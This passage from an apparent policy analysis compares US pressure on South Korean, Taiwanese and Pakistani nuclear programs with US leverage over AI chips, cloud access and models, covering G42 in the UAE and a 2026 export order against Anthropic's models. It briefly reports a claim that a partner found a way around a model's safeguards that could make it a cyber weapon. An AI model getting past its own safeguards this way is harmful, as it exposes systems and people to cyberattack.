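The United States has also changed its position on nuclear technology in South Korea. American officials spent much of 1975 trying to keep a small reprocessing plant out of the country. In 2018, according to Lanoszka, South Korea's agreements with Washington still barred it from having reprocessing facilities. At a summit in October 2025, Trump and Lee reached agreements that included nuclear-powered submarines, and Trump has since supported civilian uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

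Progress on carrying out the agreements has been slow. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reports that formal talks opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that South Korea approved its acquisition strategy on 6 November and hopes to deploy the first boat in the late 2030s, but had still not secured American fuel. Seoul wants a separate military nuclear agreement, citing the arrangement under which the United States and Britain are helping Australia get nuclear-powered submarines. Democrats have just won both houses of Congress, and a former South Korean vice defence minister expects the party's non-proliferation advocates to add constraints.

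The submarines would carry conventional weapons, but their fuel creates a safeguards problem. Article 14 of South Korea's agreement with the IAEA allows the country to take nuclear material out of normal safeguards for military uses other than explosives. Seoul has asked to begin talks under this article and has repeated its commitment to the NPT, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). The agency has good reason to want strict terms because South Korea kept false records in the 1980s.

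These concessions could work as assurance. They would narrow South Korea's gap with Japan in nuclear technology, which was its main complaint in 1975, and Washington could withhold the submarine fuel it supplied. But enrichment and reprocessing at home would make South Korea less dependent on American fuel and shorten its path to a bomb, so Washington would have less leverage when it needed more.

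### Is a democracy harder to coerce?

Park ruled a dictatorship, and Washington could press him through a few ministers and secret cables. Kelly argues that coercing today's South Korea would do the United States more harm because it is a fellow democracy. The United States claims to lead a community of democracies that settle disputes by persuasion, and threatening one of them would weaken that claim. South Korea could retaliate by limiting American use of its bases, staying out of efforts to confront China or ending cooperation on technology. Other democracies might also distance themselves from Washington.

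Kelly expects Washington to try persuasion and reassurance first. If those failed, it would have to choose between coercing South Korea and accepting its decision. Washington has accepted nuclear weapons in Britain, France, Israel and India, and in September 2001 it lifted its remaining sanctions over India's 1998 nuclear tests. It could also accept steps short of a finished weapon, such as South Korea leaving the NPT or acquiring the materials to build a bomb quickly.

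West Germany is a counterexample, since it was a democracy when Washington coerced it. Kelly acknowledges this and accepts that the United States could probably still block a democratic ally's program, so his argument is mainly about how much political damage that would do. The damage would be greater in South Korea today than in West Germany in the 1960s if an elected president had publicly promised a bomb and most voters supported it. The survey of the country's elites suggests that South Korea is unlikely to have such a president soon.

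Accepting a South Korean bomb would have drawbacks too. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports an American survey suggesting that if either Japan or South Korea acquired nuclear weapons, support for them in the other could rise quickly. In a poll of 1,207 Americans, 58 per cent supported the South Korean submarines but 71 per cent opposed a South Korean bomb (The Korea Times, *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project*, 2026). South Korea's leaders have a more immediate reason for caution. In June, Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, warned that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the submarine negotiations (Lee, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*, 2026).

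## Why did similar pressure fail in Pakistan?

Pakistan and South Korea were both buying reprocessing plants from France, and the United States set out to stop both sales. Both countries lost their plants, but Pakistan made its bomb material another way and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The Pakistani, South Korean and Taiwanese programs had looked about equally advanced when the pressure began. In December 1975, US intelligence agencies estimated that Pakistan and Taiwan could each have a crude nuclear device as early as 1978, and South Korea as early as 1979, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified documents.

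Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons after India defeated his country in the 1971 war. He opened talks with the French in 1973, before India's nuclear test in May 1974. Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, Pakistan had not joined the NPT.

### Kissinger's offer

The State Department first objected to the French plant in February 1976, a month after South Korea had given up its own. President Ford wrote to Bhutto on 19 March, welcoming South Korea's decision and asking Pakistan to consider something similar (White House, 1976). The only penalty he mentioned was that Pakistan might lose support among the American public and in Congress. Bhutto replied that the program was peaceful, safeguarded and almost two decades old (Bhutto, 1976, *Letter from Bhutto to Ford, 30 March 1976*).

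State Department officials then recommended refusing Pakistan all military aid until it cancelled the purchase. Kissinger disagreed, according to *Kissinger's Interim Decisions Regarding Pakistan's Nuclear Acquisition* (Elliott and Oakley, 1976). He held back only the A-7, an attack aircraft Pakistan wanted, and ordered his officials to speed up other arms deliveries. He planned to offer the A-7s if Pakistan bought French power reactors and put off the reprocessing plant for 15 to 25 years. Elliott, who had also worked on the South Korean case, and Oakley doubted that the reward or the penalty was large enough, because Pakistan clearly wanted to match India. Kissinger seems to have understood this. According to Dawn's *US left Pakistan defenceless*, he told his staff that July, "If you were in his place you would do the same thing."

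Kissinger took the offer to Bhutto in Lahore in August. It was for 110 aircraft, according to *Diplomacy by toast* (2017), a blog post that draws on the historian Dennis Kux. That September, Kissinger told Pakistan's ambassador that the Democrats would like to make a "horrible example" of somebody if they won the coming election, according to the American record of the meeting, the State Department's *The Pakistan Nuclear Reprocessing Issue* (1976). The phrase is often reported as Kissinger's own threat to Pakistan. He may have been harsher in Lahore, where he and Bhutto spoke alone for part of the time.

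Pakistan objected mainly to the timing of US pressure. In October its foreign affairs minister, Aziz Ahmed, told Kissinger that Washington was entitled to oppose reprocessing plants but was now doing so retroactively, three years after the project began. Kissinger answered, "Then we are at fault," according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1976). He added that he thought punitive measures tended to spread proliferation, which can't have strengthened the threat of using them against Pakistan.

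On 17 December, after Ford had lost the election, Kissinger offered A-7s and perhaps a French reactor bought with American credit, and warned that the Carter administration would make a "massive effort" against the plant. But he also promised the ambassador that if Bhutto refused, "we will do nothing and I emphasize nothing to embarrass Pakistan" (State Department's *Pakistan Reprocessing*).

American officials had threatened South Korea more directly a year earlier. In both countries they began by predicting what other politicians in Washington would do. In Seoul they also said the administration itself would withdraw $249 million in reactor credits, and the US ambassador called the alliance into question. Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, heard only the predictions, and by refusing he would forgo aircraft that Pakistan did not yet have.

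### France withdraws and the centrifuges appear

Other governments did more. By early 1977 Canada had cut off nuclear exports and technical aid to Pakistan, and France was willing to cancel its contract for the reprocessing plant, according to a British paper, *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (1977). Work continued at Chashma, the proposed site. In July General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto. In September the Carter administration stopped development aid without announcing it. The Glenn Amendment, a new US law, penalised trade in reprocessing technology.

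France then proposed changing the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that could not be used directly in a bomb. Zia refused, which convinced the French that he wanted a bomb, and they withdrew in 1978. He asked them to reconsider and never agreed to give up reprocessing. When American diplomats sought a private assurance about reprocessing, his foreign minister, Agha Shahi, replied that Pakistan had an "unfettered right to do what it wishes". Taiwan, by contrast, had readily made such promises, although it then broke them.

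The CIA had predicted that April that if the French deal collapsed, the odds of a Pakistani explosives program would "sharply diminish". It thought even a very crude device was probably many years away. But Pakistan was already secretly working on uranium enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had stolen designs for gas centrifuges from Urenco, an enrichment company in the Netherlands. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves outwards, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Many centrifuges connected in series can enrich the uranium to weapons grade.

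Centrifuges were much harder to block than the French plant. Pakistan could buy the parts from many firms, and many of the parts had ordinary industrial uses. British officials learned that Khan's network was buying inverters, which supply the high-frequency current that centrifuges need, but acted too late to stop the purchases. Pakistani engineers soon copied the inverters. The British protest of November 1978 looks like "too little, too late" in documents summarised by the National Security Archive.

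American analysts had expected Pakistan to take the plutonium route to a bomb. In 1974 they judged it "highly unlikely" that a country could build a secret centrifuge plant without their seeing some sign of it, but they did not consider that the signs might come too late. Some accounts say they also thought Pakistan was incapable of enriching uranium.

As a result, Washington rewarded Pakistan for losing the French plant just as US officials were discovering that Pakistan was turning to centrifuges instead. On 2 October 1978, Secretary of State Vance told Shahi that aid could resume. Four days later, another official told Senator John Glenn that Pakistan seemed to be seeking centrifuges. By January 1979, intelligence officials believed that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical technology.

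### Aid cut, aid restored

That month the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, showed Zia satellite photographs of the enrichment plant at Kahuta. Zia called the information ridiculous and offered to let American experts visit any site in the country. His foreign ministry later refused to allow the visits. When Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited in March, neither Zia nor Shahi denied the weapons effort, and both refused to stop it.

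The Symington Amendment now required Carter to cut off aid, which he did publicly on 6 April 1979. His advisers had decided not to "go beyond the legal requirements", so the United States made no new commitments but still paid out money it had already promised. The sums were modest, with 77 million dollars in the previous October's aid package and another 40 million under consideration. Together they were less than half the credits at stake in South Korea's reactor deal.

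Hummel thought only security guarantees against India might persuade Pakistan to stop. Two assistant secretaries of state suggested an "audacious buy-off" of $290 million in military and economic aid, but their superiors rejected it, partly because Congress would never pay a country so plainly building a bomb. The administration also tried to arrange mutual restraint between India and Pakistan, but India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, refused a joint agreement and said that if Pakistan tested a bomb he would act at once "to smash it". In November Gerard Smith, Carter's non-proliferation envoy, found "little enthusiasm" in Western Europe for a tougher line.

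The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, less than nine months after the aid cut. Washington now needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army. Carter offered Zia $400 million, more than the rejected buy-off, and Zia dismissed it as "peanuts". By April 1980, according to the CIA, officials in Islamabad believed that Washington was "reconciled to a Pakistani nuclear weapons capability".

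Congress waived the sanctions after Ronald Reagan became president, and he replaced the demand to stop with limits on how far Pakistan could go. According to State Department papers, he told Zia in December 1982 not to:

- assemble or test a nuclear device;
- transfer the technology for one;
- violate international safeguards;
- reprocess fuel outside safeguards.

The list did not mention enrichment, the method Pakistan was using. Reagan added a 5 per cent ceiling on enrichment in September 1984, but by one later estimate Pakistan already had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) shows that American officials were arguing at the time over whether to enforce the limits at all. By 1987 Pakistan had exceeded the ceiling. Kenneth Adelman, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to cut off aid, but the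 aid continued.

In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which made aid depend on an annual certification that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Dawn's *US found Zia ul Haq most patriotic liar on nukes* reports that the United States stopped assistance in 1990, soon after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Pakistan tested its weapons in May 1998, days after India tested again.

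### What was different about Pakistan?

The table compares the conditions most likely to have affected the outcome.

| Condition | South Korea | Taiwan | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| American troops or guarantee | Defence treaty and about 40,000 troops | Treaty until 1980, then arms sales and an ambiguous commitment | No troops and no guarantee against India |
| Reliance on American finance and fuel | High: loans and fuel for its power reactors | High: fuel for its power reactors | Low: some aid and arms, and a Canadian power reactor |
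| Other sources of technology and money | Few, since France and Canada cooperated with Washington | European equipment, bought piece by piece | Stolen designs, parts from many firms, Chinese help and perhaps Libyan money |
| American willingness to put the issue first | High in 1975 and 1976 | High in 1977 and 1988 | Limited before 1980 and low during the Afghan war |
| Route to bomb material | A plant bought from France | Research reactor and a secret separation plant | A plant bought from France, then secret centrifuges |
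| Nuclear-armed rival | None at the time | China | India, after its 1974 test |

Evidence that other countries funded Pakistan's program is thin. In July 1979 CIA analysts only speculated that Libya and other Islamic countries might be paying for it. China's help is better documented. In a 1983 report cited in the National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), the State Department concluded that China and Pakistan had cooperated on producing bomb material and "possibly also nuclear weapon design".

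All the differences in the table made Pakistan harder to coerce. Its leaders treated the bomb as a matter of national survival, while Park wanted one largely for political and symbolic reasons. Pakistan's leaders had less to lose, and they had the centrifuge technology before Washington knew about it. In the earlier inequality for a client's choice, the program's value was higher and the expected punishment lower. Threatening to abandon Pakistan would also have meant little, since the United States had never promised to defend it against India.

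Taiwan helps narrow the list of explanations. By 1988 it had no defence treaty, faced a nuclear-armed rival and was building a secret plant, yet it gave way almost at once. None of those conditions is enough to defeat American pressure. That leaves reliance on American finance and fuel, access to other suppliers, and Washington's willingness to press. South Korea and Taiwan were alike in all three and Pakistan differed from both, so any one of these factors could explain the outcome, or all three may have been needed. The last two were also connected. China wanted a strong Pakistan as a barrier to Soviet influence, and so did Washington after 1979, so rivalry with the Soviet Union both gave Pakistan another supplier and made the United States less willing to punish it.

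Comparing Pakistan's two projects shows the effect of the route more clearly. In 1978, Pakistan was pursuing both the French plant and the centrifuges under much the same leaders and with much the same dependence on Washington, but other governments stopped only the plant. France could do that without Pakistan's consent, while no single government could stop the centrifuges that way.

It is harder to judge whether sustained pressure would have worked, because the 1979 aid cut lasted less than nine months before Washington changed course, and the 1990 sanctions came after Pakistan could build a bomb. A better test would be a client as dependent on the US as South Korea that had stolen centrifuge designs, or a long American campaign against a client with other suppliers. Brazil, which was buying enrichment and reprocessing plants from West Germany, might have been such a test, but technical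 problems undermined the deal.

### When did Washington press hard?

In *Defending Frenemies* (2019), the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro argues that American pressure varied so much because presidents first consider the balance of power in a client's region and how soon threats to American interests there are likely to arrive. They coerce the client if the balance is favourable and the threats are distant. If the balance is unfavourable and the threats are close, they offer it arms and guarantees, or tolerate its program. Opposition in Congress can block either approach and produce a mixture of the two.

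Taliaferro argues that containing rivals and preventing proliferation sometimes conflicted, whereas the historian Francis Gavin sees them as pillars of a single American strategy. Pakistan after 1979 is a good example of such a conflict. Washington wanted Beijing as a partner against the Soviet Union, which gave it a reason to stop Taiwan from building a bomb. But China's premier, Hua Guofeng, advised European governments in 1979 against a tough line on Pakistan, and Beijing told the Americans that punishing Pakistan would be "cutting off your nose to spite your face".

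Taliaferro's theory fits the years before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan less well. Kissinger was gentle with Bhutto in 1976, more than three years before the invasion. Carter cut aid in April 1979 because the law left him little choice, even though a revolution in Iran and a communist coup in Afghanistan had made the region look more dangerous. Taliaferro can explain the cut by the role of Congress, but his theory also allows for mixed strategies, which makes it difficult to refute. The theory also concerns how hard Washington pressed, which is only part of why a client gave way.

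Israel is his example of a program that Washington came to tolerate. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson tried to stop it, but in 1969 Nixon reached a private understanding with Prime Minister Golda Meir and accepted a nuclear-armed Israel in exchange for guarantees. Other clients noticed, and Hayes and Moon report that Blue House staff drew hope from Israel's example. In a June 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Gerard Smith warned Carter that the United States could already be accused of acquiescing to Israel's program, and that a second exception for Pakistan would leave his non-proliferation policy with little consistency. Carter agreed in a handwritten note, six months before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

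## Which countries depend on the United States for AI in the same way?

American pressure on nuclear programs worked best when the client relied on the United States for its defence and for things it could not easily get elsewhere, other suppliers cooperated with Washington, and Washington cared more about stopping the program than about its other interests. Relying on the United States for defence is probably the least essential of these conditions, since Taiwan gave way without a defence treaty.

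Compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models, is the nearest thing in AI to reactor fuel. It comes from specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. A country can buy the chips, rent computing power from a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, or use a finished American model over the internet, and Washington can restrict all three.

A US cut-off would hurt some countries sooner than others, depending on what they rely on. Cloud companies can close accounts and developers can block access to models within hours. Chips that a country already owns would keep working. If a country bought the same number every year and each lasted five years, a ban on new sales would leave it with 80 per cent of its chips after one year and 40 per cent after three. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody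 can take them back from people who already have them.

The table gives a rough rating of four groups as of late 2026.

| Condition | Allies and partners that make chips or equipment | Gulf states | China | American AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the United States for defence | Yes | Largely, though the UAE has no defence treaty | No | Subject to American law |
| Relies on the United States for AI | Yes, but the United States also relies on them | Yes, above all for chips | Less and less | Need the government's permission to export |
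| Other suppliers cooperate with Washington | Mostly, and many of the suppliers are their own companies | Huawei offers an alternative | Partly | Moving abroad would be slow and hard |
| Washington puts restraint first | No | No | No | Briefly, in June 2026 |

### Allies that make the chips

Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan all depend on American military power, but the American AI industry also depends on them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips Nvidia designs and, by most estimates, about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, produce most of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies sell most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in the printing.

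If Washington punished TSMC or SK Hynix today, American AI developers would soon run short of chips. South Korea had no such leverage over the United States in 1975, because it could not have disrupted the American nuclear arsenal by withholding exports.

The United States does have some leverage over these companies. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, chip designers around the world use American software, and the US government claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government held back a licence for ASML to send one of its most advanced machines to China. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls on chipmaking equipment, again at American urging.

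In those episodes, the allies gave up sales to a third country, as France and Canada had in 1975, but they did not give up any AI work of their own. Washington has shown that it can organise suppliers, which is easier than making an ally abandon a national project.

Such a demand would also have little legal basis. South Korea had joined the NPT by 1975, but no treaty forbids any of these allies from training an advanced AI model.

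### How G42 cut its Chinese ties

The Gulf states are closer to South Korea's old position. They have money and energy but make no advanced chips. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, by researchers who visited the country in late 2024, puts its AI investment at many tens of billions of dollars, possibly more than a hundred billion. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes the region's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia, which makes them vulnerable to trouble at a single company.

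The UAE's leading AI company is G42, based in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. For years G42 bought servers and other equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology company that Washington has blacklisted. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Middle East Eye, American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles.

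Biden administration officials pressed G42 to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies. The CIA also produced a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, according to New York Times reporting cited by Fortune (2023). The officials had leverage because G42 wanted Nvidia's best chips, and the exporter needed an American licence to ship them.

G42 gave way within months. In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides," and said G42 would phase out its purchases from Huawei, as Fortune (2023) reported. According to CSIS, G42 had sold its stakes in three Chinese technology companies the month before, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In February 2024 its investment arm said it had sold all its holdings in China. G42 also scrapped Chinese hardware that one of its representatives valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although a sizable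 portion had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials told the researchers that their staff had seen the Huawei equipment being removed.

### What G42 received

The first reward came from Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft said it had consulted both governments closely. Two months later, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a positive development because it had pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024).

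In late 2024 the US government reportedly licensed exports of Nvidia chips to a site in the UAE that Microsoft would operate. G42 and its subsidiary Khazna were building three data centres for Microsoft, with a combined 160 megawatts of power and room for the equivalent of nearly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A year later the Trump administration approved the export of tens of thousands of advanced chips to G42 itself and to its Saudi rival Humain, according to Middle East Eye.

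In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can too, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it.

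G42 was buying Huawei servers three years ago. Its executives have since held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

### How the United States checks compliance

Many of the checks date from the Microsoft deal. CSIS, citing press reports, writes that G42 is not allowed to use Microsoft's services or the chips for surveillance, and that it needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. Contractors for the US Department of Defense audit the data centres that Microsoft operates for weaknesses that China could exploit. American export licences also require inspections, record-keeping and the reporting of breaches.

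G42 told the researchers that it had done more than the US government required. It had adopted more than 100 controls from a US government security standard, and it vetted its customers, especially those that trained the most advanced models. One executive complained that compliance was so expensive that G42 was losing business to less strict competitors.

In February 2026 G42 built monitoring into its own data centres to American specifications, The Next Web reports. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the State Department acknowledged the company's progress on what the two governments call a "Regulated Technology Environment". G42 and its American partners were also exploring a "common operating picture", a military term for a display that several parties can see at once. The Commerce Department also keeps an export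 control officer in the UAE.

The CSIS researchers toured one data centre and found nothing to contradict the claim that its security matched American commercial standards. They were less sure that commercial standards would stop a foreign intelligence service. They also pointed out that people can use chips remotely, so someone could divert computing power without moving any hardware.

### Did the UAE really choose sides?

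There is good evidence that G42 removed its Huawei equipment, since Microsoft's staff reportedly saw it happen. The sale of its Chinese investments is less convincing, because Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. CSIS regards the transfer as closer to a reorganisation than a true divestment.

The rest of the UAE did not cut its ties with China. The state-owned telecoms company e&, which held 40 per cent of Khazna as of 2021, kept working with both Huawei and Microsoft. The UAE's air force trained with China's in Xinjiang in July 2024. Beijing has retaliated against other countries for removing Chinese equipment but made no public complaint about G42. The researchers wondered whether the two governments had a private understanding. One senior strategist told them that a complete break with China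 was "anathema" to UAE policymakers.

The UAE is hedging between two suppliers, which is sensible for a country in its position. Officials repeatedly told the researchers that they had sided with the United States in AI because they believed it had the better technology. If they stopped believing this, they could turn back to China, as they had already done for 5G. A Microsoft executive argued that G42 would soon find it too difficult to switch. CSIS is sceptical, because large AI companies have the engineers to move between systems and G42 was deliberately buying chips from several designers. However, those other designers are also subject to American export controls.

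The expiry date on G42's approval helps Washington keep its leverage, because it can simply decline to renew. But each concession has so far led to another request, first about Chinese hardware, then about monitoring and now about ownership. A client that expects this to continue has less reason to believe compliance will ever be enough. UAE officials had already complained to CSIS that American rules kept changing and that nobody would tell them how to earn a better status. The July 2026 upgrade partly addressed these complaints, but it also gave away some leverage, because the licence-free access for government agencies has no expiry date. Washington could still reverse this quickly, since it can make such rules without public consultation.

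Washington wants other things from the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) credits the country with supporting American interests, including in Epic Fury, a recent military operation. The rule itself mentions more than a trillion dollars of UAE investment in the United States.

Some of the interests may be private. The Commerce Department promised to "favorably review" chip exports involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee have also examined the intelligence warnings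 about G42 and the dealings between Sheikh Tahnoun and the Trump family's company. This doesn't prove that the payments bought the policy, but a threat to cut off G42 is probably less believable now than in 2023, much as threats to Pakistan lost force once Washington needed its help in Afghanistan.

The most important difference from the nuclear cases is that the United States asked G42 to change partners, never to stop developing AI. It rewarded compliance with more compute. If Washington demanded that G42 stop training advanced models, it would remove what made compliance attractive, and Huawei's offer would look better.

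In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, the UAE agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its own territory. This was a small sacrifice because the country could still generate electricity with reactors and fuel bought abroad. In a similar bargain for AI, the United States would offer finished models and the chips to run them, and the other country would promise not to train the most powerful models. Microsoft planned to use its UAE data centres to run models, not to train them. But the same chips can often do both, whereas a power reactor cannot reprocess its own fuel.

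### A government and its own companies

In 2026 the United States used its leverage most forcefully against an American company. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

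David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

Before this order, the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to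 Fable an Export?* calls the question unsettled, and one customer sued. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic complied without waiting for a court. On 26 June the department exempted a group of trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 was back in public use on 1 July.

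On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited for official approval before a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order to Anthropic worked as an implicit threat to the whole industry. In his executive order of 2 June, President Trump had asked companies to cooperate voluntarily and stated that nothing in the section on advanced models authorised mandatory licensing. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, but after 12 June it could hardly assume that it was safe to refuse.

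The administration has still not published the framework for this cooperation, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Companies are easier to coerce than allies. A government can use its courts and police against them, and they have no other protector to turn to. But the June order lasted only 18 days, and it restricted who could use two models but did not require Anthropic to stop developing new ones. Keeping the order in place would have become damaging, because AI companies rely heavily on foreign researchers.

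The order also offered little assurance, because the government had published no standard that Anthropic could meet and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Pentagon decision to blacklist the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, which made it look more like a punishment. In July, the Commerce Department named eight American companies that could bring advanced chips into the UAE without a licence, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic. The department gave no reason in the rule, and Anthropic can apply. But a company that cannot tell what would satisfy the government has a reason to keep its best models to itself and disclose less about them.

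### What the allies learned

Foreign governments had no part in the dispute but lost access anyway. Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for security weaknesses, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that the US government forced Anthropic to cut off allies' access, even though it insists that no supplier should be able to do that to the United States.

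Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to such models "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Fortune (2026) reported renewed calls in Europe for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and computing infrastructure that a country controls itself. In *Mythos Export Controls?*, the South Korean journalist Kim (2026) described allies realizing that Washington could cut them off whenever it chose. More than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

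The immediate damage was modest. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* correctly predicted that access would return. It also notes that the European Union had in any case received Mythos about two months after the first American organisations did.

As coercion, the order resembled Carter's troop withdrawal more than the campaign against the French plant, because the allies could have done nothing to prevent it. It proved that Washington could cut them off, but it made no demand they could meet. Its main effect on them was probably to make independence look more valuable. They will struggle to become independent soon, since a European or Korean model would still need chips that Nvidia designs. But if they succeed, the United States will have lost some of its leverage without gaining any restraint in return.

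### China and the limits of the comparison

China does not rely on the United States for its defense, so Washington cannot threaten to withdraw protection. CSIS concludes that American export controls have limited both the quality and the number of the AI chips that China can make, but have also given Beijing a strong reason to build its own supply. Chinese companies have still produced strong models, including what are now the best open-weight ones. In late 2024 an executive at a leading American developer told one of the CSIS researchers that the supposed 18-month American lead was "clearly wrong".

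In 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on exporting some advanced chips to China and Macau, according to Warner Norcross + Judd's *BIS Revises Export Controls for Semiconductors and UAVs*. Selling more chips might keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, but it also helps them train better models.

The most dangerous AI work is happening in the United States and China. The Center for American Progress lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, followed by Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and by companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. No outside power both protects and supplies either country, so nobody can coerce them the way the United States coerced South Korea and Taiwan. This is a serious problem for applying the nuclear cases to AI. American pressure kept South Korea and Taiwan from building a first bomb, but did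 nothing about the thousands of nuclear weapons the United States and the Soviet Union already had.

AI projects in the Gulf are much smaller than those in the United States. Microsoft's three planned data centres in the UAE would hold the equivalent of nearly 100,000 H100 chips. At about the same time, Elon Musk's company xAI announced plans to put a million chips in one American facility. The United States could have closed every AI project in the Gulf without noticeably slowing the leading developers.

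It also doesn't want to. In 1975 the United States wanted fewer countries to have reprocessing plants. Today it wants more countries to build data centres, as long as they use American technology and keep Huawei out. If it told an ally to stop training advanced models while American companies continued, the ally would suspect it of protecting a commercial lead. South Korea resented being treated worse than Japan, and an ally in this position would have a much stronger complaint.

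For now, the United States has leverage mainly over second-rank AI projects, and it uses that leverage to win customers. The kind of pressure it put on South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s would become relevant only if it decided to limit AI, presumably including AI built by its own companies.

### Would restraint by allies still matter?

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit their most powerful AI systems, the limit would not last long unless it also applied in the UAE, because developers could move the work there. Leading cloud and AI companies told CSIS researchers that nearly all of them would find the UAE at least as attractive as the United States for very large data centres if export licences kept coming quickly. The UAE has plentiful energy and builds fast. G42 hoped for 10 to 100 times the capacity in its agreement with Microsoft.

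China would also want to know what America's allies were doing. In the 1960s, one of the Soviet Union's main aims in negotiating the NPT was to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The United States had the leverage to get West Germany to accept this, which made the larger agreement possible. Beijing might likewise refuse to limit its own developers if Japanese, South Korean or Gulf projects could continue with American chips.

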